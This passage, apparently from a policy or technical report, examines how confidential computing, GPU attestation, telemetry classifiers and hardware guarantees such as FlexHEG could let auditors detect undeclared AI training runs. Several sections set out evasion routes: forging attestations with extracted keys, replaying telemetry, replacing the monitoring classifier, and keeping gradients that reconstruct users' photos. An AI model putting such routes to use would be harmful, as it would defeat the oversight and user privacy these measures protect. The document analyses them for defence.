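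The accounting firm EY has examined part of this process. Its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers the year to April 2026 and concludes that Apple's controls over preparing and certifying servers were effective. Several people must approve each step, and every server must pass five checks before it receives a certificate. EY did not examine physical security at the three companies that house some of the servers, and it gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services. The report is intended for Apple, its enterprise customers and members of its security research programme, and only they may rely on it.

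In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run PCC on Google's computers, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that reduce the reliance on a single company. One is an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which should make it harder to add a machine secretly. The other is a requirement that any component that could leak user data if compromised must have attestations based on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. One vendor alone should then be unable to forge them.

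Apple still approves all the software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that outsiders can inspect the open-source software Apple and Google built for the layer beneath the virtual machines. Not all the protections were in place at the start, and Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's.

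### A listed program can still keep data

Even with genuine hardware and an honest log, the phone can verify only which program will receive the data. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested how far a program listed in the log could misbehave without being caught. They studied Apple Reference Image, which certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone uploads the unprocessed picture to PCC, where a program must read it to check it and produce the finished photograph.

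The researchers built a small imitation of the service with two server programs. One processed a photograph and kept nothing. The other did the same work but also computed a gradient from the picture, as if it were training a model, and stored it. Both programs' measurements were in the log, and the client accepted both. For each of 27 photographs, the two programs returned identical files.

The stored gradient took up about 48 KB, and the researchers reconstructed a 64 × 64-pixel version of the photograph from it almost perfectly. This is possible because each unit in a fully connected first layer multiplies the input values x by its weights and adds a number called the bias. If δ is the gradient for the bias, the gradient for the weights is δ · x, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back the input.

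If a picture has two pixels, with brightness 0.2 and 0.7, and δ is 0.5, the gradient for the weights is (0.10, 0.35). Dividing both numbers by 0.5 gives 0.2 and 0.7 again. A company could therefore delete every photograph, as promised, and still keep data that reveals them.

Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this, and their test assumes that the log already lists the dishonest program. On the real service, Apple would also have to publish that program, and a researcher might find the extra code. The program would also have to send the gradient off the server before a restart, which makes the server's storage unreadable. The experiment shows that the phone's check cannot distinguish an honest listed program from a dishonest one. Users depend on researchers to read the software, and on Apple to withdraw a release if researchers find a problem.

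### What Apple chooses not to record

Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail records events, such as a deployment or a blocked request, whereas PCC's public log records software releases. Apple designed the PCC servers to keep as little as possible about what happens on them, and they have no general-purpose logging. Only log entries and performance figures of types that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance may leave a server, and a separate program filters the entries for personal data. Apple says that it keeps no prompts or answers once a request is complete.

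This protects users from curious employees and from anyone who might later demand or steal the records, but it also removes evidence. If the bank ran its mortgage chatbot on the same principles, the public log would show which software could have been running when the customer received the unsuitable advice. But the bank would have no copy of the conversation, so the reviewers would have to ask the customer for one. They also could not search other conversations to find out how many other customers received the same advice.

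A system can preserve some of this evidence without giving up privacy. For example, it could give a signed record only to the user, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design. That would help with individual complaints, but a regulator still could not count failures that nobody reported.

Some of Apple's newer features need to retain more data. ConductAtlas lists among its topics an agent that holds longer conversations and keeps a limited amount of information between requests.

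### Similar services from Meta and Google

Meta's Private Processing provides AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, without letting Meta read the messages. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), it runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs with TEEs, and Meta has also used it to build Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its AI assistant.

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, all of which Meta has since fixed. The firm warns that any input the hardware does not measure can become a weakness. A summary on thenote.app gives the example of settings that the system loaded after the hardware took its measurement. Such settings can change what a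 program does without changing its measurement, so an attestation would still have looked correct.

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. According to Google's technical brief, only attested programs can run on the trusted servers, administrators have no access to those programs, and the servers check each other's attestations before they exchange data. The first uses included suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries in Google's Recorder app. TechInformed reports that an external auditor validated the initial design. Reviewing a design provides less assurance than examining the finished system, because programmers can introduce faults when they build the system or change it later. Trail of Bits found the flaws in WhatsApp's system in time because it examined the system itself.

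### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, doubts that these measures are good enough for private messages. Its September article, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), compares server-side TEEs with end-to-end encryption, which mathematically guarantees that only the participants' devices, and not the company carrying a message, can decrypt it. AI features make it less clear what the company can read. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned when the computation stays on the user's device, but they question whether TEEs solve the problem once it moves to a company's server.

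The American Civil Liberties Union published a similar criticism of Meta's Private Processing in 2025. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* summarizes the argument that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially when the adversary is as powerful as Meta. It recommends running any AI on the user's own device.

Apple had accepted part of this argument in 2024. Its description of PCC explains that a model has to read a request to answer it, so "complete end-to-end encryption is not an option". Apple argues that PCC is much safer than an ordinary cloud service, and its design supports that. But PCC does not meet the EFF's standard, which is the protection that encrypted messages have now, because users must trust Apple's keys, hardware and software reviews as well as the mathematics.

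The EFF also wants users to have an easy way to turn off AI access and opposes letting a device's built-in AI read encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple devices decided in the background whether to use PCC, did not tell the user, and had no setting that kept all AI tasks on the device. Apple became somewhat more open about this in July 2026, when it added a notice for features that send data to Google's servers (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*).

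### Attestation for business customers

Apple and Google use attestation to protect people who use their devices, but businesses that buy access to a model generally cannot get attestation. *Beyond Training* found this for Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The survey rates 15 of 20 ways to govern AI systems in use as deployable now, but that rating requires only that some large provider uses the underlying technology commercially, not that customers can obtain the evidence. It rates none of the 20 as adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

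Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines generate attestation reports, according to its release notes. A business can rent one of these machines, install an open model and obtain evidence about the software on it. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, a certificate authority, now offers independent attestation on Google Cloud, so customers need not rely entirely on Google to check its own machines, as the evaluators in the Gemini pilot did. A business that buys answers from a secret model cannot do this, because it never receives the weights to install.

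The reports also depend on the security of the processors that produce them. In its release notes, Google Cloud announced a vulnerability in Intel's TEE firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's TEE in April.

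## Attested AI chips and proposals to monitor computing power

A run on letters-B in another building does not appear in the logs or attestations of the letter-writing company's main servers. To find it, an auditor would have to know which chips the company has and what each is doing.

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such rules rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them. This is one reason for the interest in monitoring chips. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors that only a few factories can make, so a regulator could count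 and watch them more easily than data or software.

### How NVIDIA extends attestation to the GPU

Language models run mainly on GPUs, so an attestation that covers only the ordinary processor (CPU) leaves out the machine that does most of the work. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. It starts from a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE that an Intel or AMD processor creates, and adds the GPU to it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the steps:

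1. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A key that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture establishes its identity.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret key, which they use to encrypt what they send each other.
3. The GPU supplies signed evidence about its firmware and settings, and a verifier checks it.
4. If the check succeeds, the user's programs can run on the GPU.
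5. Before the virtual machine shuts down, the system clears the GPU's state.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. The machine's owner can also read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. Both sides also count the messages, so decryption fails if the owner resends an old one. Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt data directly on its connection to a compatible CPU, which avoids the extra copying.

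NVIDIA runs a service that does the checking in step 3. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the service compares the GPU and CPU reports with reference values, and the customer then releases secrets such as the key to a model's weights. Users of this service rely on NVIDIA to make the chip, install its key and check its report, much as users of Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon.

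With this arrangement, an auditor could confirm that the company's training program, including its logging hook, had access to a genuine GPU with known firmware. However, the GPU's report does not list the calculations the GPU performed. NVIDIA also designed the system to keep a customer's work secret from whoever owns the machine, and this would also keep a hidden run on letters-B secret.

### The effect on speed

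In July 2026, NVIDIA measured how much confidential mode slows Qwen3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on B300 GPUs. Across tests with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.0–7.5% for short prompts and by 1.0–3.6% for long ones. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 throughput results reached that level.

The slowdown has two main causes. Confidential mode adds a delay each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, which matters most when the pieces are small, and it slows data transfer between the two.

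Wang and colleagues' tests on an H100 showed larger losses, of 15% to 18%. Newer hardware and NVIDIA's changes to the serving software may explain part of the difference, but the models and settings also differed. Both tests measured only how fast a model answers requests, so they don't cover training.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPU enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. Ansari repeated this claim in April 2026, citing another paper from 2025. NVIDIA's documents contradict it. By August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper described modes that protect eight GPUs together, and the newest generation covers more GPUs.

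| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs in one server | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack | Encrypted |

Hopper's version is the weakest. NVIDIA left NVLink, the fast connection between its GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance, but the attestation does cover all eight GPUs and the four switches that link them. The mode works only in NVIDIA's air-cooled servers with that layout.

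NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for customers who run their software in confidential containers, includes multi-GPU operation for the H100, H200 and B200. It requires the customer to assign all the GPUs in a server to one virtual machine. This would help an auditor, because the company could not attest four of a server's eight GPUs and use the other four for something else. But the requirement is a condition for a supported installation, and an auditor would still need evidence that the company had met it.

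NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack, which NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes as a single security domain. VentureBeat describes it as the first system of its size to protect CPUs, GPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA lists the platform's chips as in full production.

The claim that confidential computing does not work across several GPUs is therefore out of date. Ansari's broader doubt about using it to attest an entire frontier training run is still partly justified. Such a run can occupy thousands of GPUs, enough to fill dozens of these racks or more. An auditor would have to check every rack's attestation and then establish that the racks had worked on the same job.

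NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" version, in which an AI developer directly controls a dedicated server without having to trust the company that houses it. This protects the developer's model weights from that company, but it helps an outside auditor who distrusts the developer only if the developer agrees to share the attestation evidence.

### Recognizing training from a GPU's readings

GPUs already report some information about their activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, investigated whether this is enough to tell when a GPU is training a model. They used nine readings that NVIDIA's standard management software provides:

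- how busy the GPU and its memory are, and how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the amount of data entering and leaving over the main connection to the CPU.

The software took each reading once a second, which did not measurably slow the GPU. None of the readings contains a model's weights, training data or code.

Training is visible in these numbers because it takes about three times as much computation and energy as answering requests, for the same amount of text. Answering a request only requires running the text forwards through the layers. Training also passes gradients back through them, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Someone monitoring a GPU does not know how much text it has processed, so the researchers also used patterns over time, such as regular rises and falls in power.

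The readings came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. These comprised 867 training runs, 352 runs in which a finished model answered requests or did similar work, and 185 runs of other kinds, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs were designed to look like something else. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

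The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees (here 400), to label each 30-second stretch as training or not. They never used parts of the same run to both train and test the classifier. It labeled 98.2% of stretches correctly, recognizing 98.9% of the training stretches and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on kinds of disguise it had not seen before.

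The false alarms could matter a good deal. Suppose a data centre mostly answers customers' requests, and only 100 of every 10,000 stretches are training. At the study's rates, the classifier would flag about 99 of those 100, plus 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. A regulator could wait for a long series of alarms before investigating, but a customer's program that resembles training may set off the alarm repeatedly. Rahman and Tajdari note that users can change the classifier's threshold. Doing so would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more training.

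If a regulator received these readings from every GPU the company owned, it could notice undeclared training in the second building. The regulator could not tell letters-A from letters-B, because both produce similar readings. The company could also declare a harmless run to explain the activity, and the regulator would then need logs or attestation to check the declaration.

### Three conditions for trusting the readings

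The value of the readings depends on who collects them. If the company rents GPUs, the cloud provider controls the underlying machine and can take the readings itself. If the company owns the GPUs, it controls all the software and could send the regulator invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold only if the readings are trustworthy, and list three hardware-backed parts that such a monitor would need.

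The first is a protected reading path. The monitoring program must get its values from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as an attested enclave at the edge of the GPU's firmware. Otherwise, the operator could put its own software between the GPU and the monitoring program and report that an active GPU was idle.

The second is signed telemetry. The hardware would sign the readings with a key the operator does not have, so nobody could replace them on the way to the regulator. Each report would also need a fresh nonce. Otherwise, during a training run, the operator could resend readings from a quiet period.

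The third part is attested monitoring software, including the classifier's settings. Without attestation, a company could leave the readings untouched and replace the classifier with one that never labels anything as training.

With these parts, a regulator would have to trust the chip and its keys instead of the company's logging code, and an owner with physical access might be able to extract the keys. NVIDIA would also have to reconcile the monitor with confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode disables the detailed counters programmers use to measure performance, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. Rahman and Tajdari's readings are coarser, but they are useful to a regulator because they also help reveal what a program is doing.

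### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would put the monitor in control of everything that enters or leaves the chip. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple published it in 2025. Ansari describes its main component as a guarantee processor, a small secure processor next to the AI chip that monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers, encrypts the data and keeps a verifiable record.

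The guarantees are called "flexible" because the guarantee processor's rules are software, which the parties to an agreement could update without replacing the chips. One rule might limit the total computation in a training run, and another might require a digest of the training data. The designers suggest that certain permissions could require approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. They also recommend open-source designs for the processor so that outsiders who have to trust it can inspect it.

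A protective enclosure surrounds both chips. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the system erases its secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Ideally, an owner who opened the enclosure would have a useless chip and no key for forging records.

Unlike the logging systems in earlier sections, FlexHEG could support a claim that something did not happen. Suppose a chip can do 100 units of computation in a month, and its guarantee processor has signed records for 70 units of training on letters-A, 25 units of customers' requests and 5 units of idle time. These add up to 100, so the chip had no capacity left for a run on letters-B. This accounting has to cover every chip the company could use, because a single omitted server would leave room for a hidden run.

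Nobody has built such a device to the required standard. Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They estimate that a high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve. Ansari adds that the literature has not yet addressed how much a chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

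Petrie has also proposed a design without an enclosure, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block stops an essential circuit when its allowance of computation runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once each block also has defences against physical attack.

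The cheapest option would be to adapt the counters that GPUs already have. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because chip makers intended the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. They might be good enough for a domestic regulator and a cooperative cloud provider.

### What exists and what still needs research

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to being usable. The following table gives examples from each level and shows how they could help find an undeclared run.

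| Ansari's rating | Examples | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections | Signs of heavy computing at a known site or provider |
| Near-term | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location | A list of chips and their approximate positions |
| Needs research | On-chip counting of operations, attested workloads for regulators, FlexHEG | Evidence of what a chip computed |
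| Speculative | Training that starts only after several governments sign | Prevention of unapproved runs on participating chips |

Two of Ansari's assessments need updating. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads, but Rahman and Tajdari have since done so. Ansari also placed attested workloads in the research category partly because they were supposedly restricted to one GPU. That reason no longer holds, but they still belong in that category because existing chips may not withstand an owner who attacks the hardware.

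A location check measures how long a chip takes to sign a nonce from a trusted server and send it back. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km, the distance light covers in that time, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. According to research that Ansari cites, a few dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

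This finds only registered chips that respond. Chips that a company bought before the registry began, smuggled in or obtained from a maker outside the system would not appear. Inspectors could look for them using infrared images, which can show the heat of an undeclared data centre. Power use is another clue, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published error rates.

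A company could also stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work among cloud providers. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which could in theory be split into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Each provider's records could be accurate, but the providers would have to compare them to see the whole run.

### Chip-security legislation in the United States

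The Chip Security Act deals with the location of chips and aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to enable reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable.

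The bill leaves the mechanism open. The options include inspections, company statements and signals that a GPU sends to prove its location. Company statements would again depend on the company's honesty. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the inspections are only "periodic", so a company with notice could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. Foster had nothing in writing,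 and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The bill was not law in mid-November 2026. Lawmakers were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December. The bill would only help the government locate exported chips. It would not reveal what those chips compute or cover chips that an American company uses at home.

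### Objections and replies

Monitoring raises privacy concerns even when it does not expose data or weights. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the regulator can answer its question from their readings without seeing either. But a series of readings would show when a company trains, for how long and on how many GPUs, which its competitors would like to know. The attested software could classify the readings on site and send the regulator only the result. That would expose less, but the regulator could not reexamine a doubtful case.

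Some proposals would also let a regulator slow down or disable chips remotely. Since American companies dominate the design of these chips, other countries fear that this would give the United States control over their computing. Ansari contrasts such a regulator with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with governments' consent and cannot switch them off. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. A system that could only report would avoid this danger, but an oppressive government could still misuse a chip registry, and large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

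Older chips are a practical obstacle because putting a security processor in new chips does not protect those already in use. The nine readings are available on NVIDIA GPUs since the Pascal generation of 2016, so cloud providers could use them to check for training by customers on many older chips. However, Rahman and Tajdari tested nothing older than Ampere, from 2020. To monitor the owner of older chips, a regulator would have to rely on inspections and purchase records, because those chips would lack the protected reading path. Older chips also fall behind new ones in speed, but better training methods partly offset this by reducing the computation a given model needs.

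Foreign supply may be the hardest problem. Hardware controls work best while nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories, and China is investing heavily in factories of its own. Ansari cites one assessment that puts Chinese independence in chipmaking years or decades away, and another that describes Chinese chips approaching recent Western ones. Ansari also quotes an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. On that schedule, a programme that began now would cover much of the world's computing power between 2032 and 2034, and only if Chinese manufacturers had agreed to install the same hardware or had failed to catch up.

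## Attestation when the operator has physical control of the machine

Every hardware attestation depends on a signing key that the machine's owner should not be able to extract. Chip makers sold confidential computing mainly to customers who rent servers and do not want the cloud company to read their data. The cloud company owns the servers, but it would risk a large business by tampering with them. In an audit of the letter-writing company, the server's owner may be the suspect, and the server may be in a locked room that only the company can enter.

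### If the signing key is no longer secret

Suppose the company has removed the logging hook, which changes its training program's measurement to d130, and has the attestation key of one of its processors. When the auditor sends a fresh nonce, the company can use the key on any computer to sign a report that contains the nonce and the approved measurement, 4e9b. The report passes all the auditor's checks because they are based on the assumption that only the processor can use the key.

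Anything that relies on the report then fails too. In Bicakci's design, the report certifies a second key that signs each output, so a forger could certify a key of their own and use it to sign false log entries. An auditor who encrypts secret test questions for an attested enclave might instead be encrypting them for the company. A report that reached an outside notary before the key leaked is still good evidence, but the auditor has to know when the leak happened.

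NVIDIA's GPUs have their own keys, but only the CPU's report identifies the program that sends work to the GPU. If that report is false, the auditor can be misled about which program is using the GPU, even when the GPU's own report is accurate. Intel's verification service can check both reports together, which Intel describes as more secure than attesting the GPU alone, but the combined check still depends on the CPU's key being secret.

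### The findings of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to servers showed they could break both Intel's and AMD's current protections and forge attestations, according to SecurityWeek and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

In response to the 2025 findings, Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

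In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) sets out what its TEEs should withstand. Intel offers two modes, Logical Integrity and Cryptographic Integrity, but not every processor supports the second.

| Protection of data in memory | Against software, both modes | Against physical attack, Logical Integrity | Against physical attack, Cryptographic Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can read it | Yes | Partial | Partial |
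| Nobody can change it unnoticed | Yes | No | Partial |
| Nobody can put back an older version | Yes | No | No |

Critics object that the exclusion defeats the purpose of the technology. Bruce Schneier, who designed the 1998 logging protocol with Kelsey, accepts in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that the attacks require physical access, but adds that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The security researcher HD Moore makes a similar objection in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). The industry's own definition partly supports them. The Confidential Computing Consortium, as quoted by Bertani et al. in *Confidential Computing*, wants to make it uneconomic for a platform's "owner, operator, or exploiter" to get at what a TEE protects.

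Whom NVIDIA trusts depends on how a customer uses its hardware. In the bare-metal setup for AI developers, NVIDIA trusts the developer's own software and administrators, so an auditor would be relying on the people being audited. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, an unofficial guide by ksayid, lists opening the chip package to probe its memory as out of scope.

NVIDIA also advertises protection for models that run on a customer's premises, where the customer has physical control of the machine. If the machine has an Intel or AMD processor, that protection does not cover attacks that the processor maker excludes, and a fix would have to start with Intel or AMD. NVIDIA's newest systems use its own CPUs, which the published findings do not cover.

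Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attested connection may not end at the machine that was attested, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). SEAT, the IETF working group for attested connections, is adding formal verification to its standards. Formal verification is a mathematical check that a protocol has the properties its designers intended. It can expose a faulty protocol before people depend on it, but it would not help with a leaked key, since it is normally done on the assumption that the keys are secret.

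### Revoking keys and outdated firmware

A manufacturer that learns of a leaked key can add the key's certificate to a revocation list, and verifiers that consult the list will then reject the key's signatures. Intel updated its lists after the 2025 researchers produced false attestations with a genuine key. It warned that a sample verification tool still contained an old copy of the list and would continue to accept the false attestations. NVIDIA runs an online service that reports whether a certificate for one of its GPUs is still valid (Newsom, *NVIDIA Attestation*). A verifier can query the service during each check instead of keeping a list.

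Outdated firmware requires a different process, which Intel calls TCB Recovery. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for the TEE to be secure. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, Intel issues new signed components, and the machines' owners install them. Later attestations show whether a machine has the update, so an auditor can refuse reports from machines that lack it.

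AMD has used firmware to address one physical attack, even though the attack was out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as an additional layer of defence. AMD released some of them in December 2025.

Owners do not always keep their machines up to date. In 2024, a researcher claimed to have extracted a root key for SGX, Intel's older TEE. Intel (2024) replied that the machines involved lacked the latest mitigations and the recommended configuration. The owner decides whether to install updates, so an auditor who suspects the owner has to check that they are installed.

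Revocation and TCB Recovery work only for problems that somebody has reported. Academic researchers tell the manufacturer their findings, but a company that had extracted a key to deceive its auditor would keep quiet. The key would stay off the revocation list, and TCB Recovery would not expose it either if the machine's firmware was current.

### Letting somebody else hold the hardware

The company could be required to train on servers in an independent data centre, where it would have only software access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* favours this approach for now. Its author works for Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The essay distinguishes attestation, which identifies the processor and its software, from custody, which concerns who can touch the machine. Large cloud companies offer good custody. Google's data centres, for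 example, have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control.

The auditor must then trust the data centre's operator and staff. The operator also has to be independent of the company. Google and Amazon rent out servers but also develop AI models, so they could not be neutral custodians of their own models.

The essay also warns that a US national security letter, which demands records and can bar the recipient from disclosing the demand, could force a cloud company or chip maker to help break a TEE. The government issued more than 11,000 such letters in 2023. But demanding records is different from ordering a company to tamper with a server, and the essay acknowledges that part of its argument is speculative. The danger is greater for the secrecy of a model or a test than for the accuracy of a training log, because a government would less often have reason to falsify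 a log.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. The essay reports that every blockchain network that responded publicly to the 2025 findings either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so. Secret Network, for instance, admits machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud without manual approval, but other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote. These decisions show that people who depend on TEEs take custody seriously, but not how often a guarded data centre would stop a determined insider.

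### Proving who owns a machine and where it stands

An ordinary Intel attestation looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or in the company's basement. Intel's proposed remedy is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe in a draft submitted to the IETF. It works as follows:

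1. Each machine has an identifier, which its attestations include.
2. An issuer, such as a cloud company, signs a statement that the machine with this identifier belongs to a named owner. The statement has a start date and an end date.
3. The verifier checks the issuer's signature and the dates, then compares the identifier in the statement with the one in the attestation.
4. If they match, the verifier gives the auditor the owner's name, and the auditor decides whether that owner is acceptable.

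If the company claimed to be training at an independent data centre but used its own server, the data centre would not have issued a matching endorsement. Bronk and colleagues state that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it, so the auditor now has to trust the issuer. The issuer need not be the owner, so the auditor also has to decide which issuers may vouch for which owners.

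The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement before it expires, and Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years. If a cloud company sells a server during that time, the old endorsement could still match the machine. Bronk and colleagues therefore recommend a factory reset whenever a machine changes owners, because the reset gives it a new identifier.

An endorsement also names the owner of a machine but not the machine's address or physical condition. If somebody extracted the key from a properly endorsed server, reports forged with it would also match the endorsement.

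There is little practical experience with these endorsements. In spring 2026, Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool for producing them. That version extracted the machines' identifiers. According to the essay, there was no known equivalent for AMD's processors. Attestations from Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Microsoft's Azure already include the cloud company's signature. When the essay was written, attestations from Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines did not, although Google was reportedly working on adding one.

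Proof of Cloud, an alliance whose backers include several blockchain projects, is meant for cases where the operator cannot or will not sign an endorsement. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. The auditor has to trust both the witnesses and the provider. The witnesses must verify every processor separately, which would be slow for a large data centre. The alliance has also specified a cryptographic check and continuous monitoring but has deployed neither, and the public could not yet search its register of hardware.

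The signal-timing check that Ansari describes can place a chip within a region, but it is not precise enough to distinguish a guarded building from the one next door. It also depends on the chip's signing key, so it would fail if that key leaked.

### Enclosures and inspection

A tamper-evident enclosure, such as the still unbuilt one in the FlexHEG proposal, would let the company keep its server while making the server harder to open unnoticed. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is adding some physical protection to its silicon. The announcement appears to concern Versal, a line of programmable chips, not the server processors that create confidential virtual machines.

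A more distant possibility is a chip that would regenerate its signing key when needed, rather than store it, from tiny physical variations in its silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy these variations. The Trustless TEE Initiative is pursuing this idea, along with open chip designs and a way to inspect finished chips without damaging them. The essay describes the key-generation work as a four-year programme and the complete TEE as still needing a feasibility study.

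An auditor who relies on an enclosure has to trust its designer and manufacturer. Unless the enclosure reports intrusions itself, someone also has to inspect it. In that case, the inspectors have to be competent and honest, and the company must not be able to replace a broken seal with a convincing copy.

Random inspections are more likely to find tampering if the auditor keeps a list of machines. Suppose the company has 1,000 servers and inspectors examine 100 of them at random. Without a list, the company might need to steal a key from only one server to misrepresent many, and the inspectors would have a 10% chance of finding the server it tampered with. If the auditor instead expects a separate report from each registered server, the company needs a different key for every server it wants to misrepresent. To misrepresent 20 servers, it would have to tamper with all 20, and the inspectors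 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

The calculation assumes that tampering always leaves a visible trace and that the list includes every server. Apple's checks on its PCC servers show that a company can inspect hardware systematically before it goes into service. EY's favourable report on those checks is some evidence that staff follow the procedures, but not that the procedures would stop an owner who wanted to cheat.

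### Stronger memory protection

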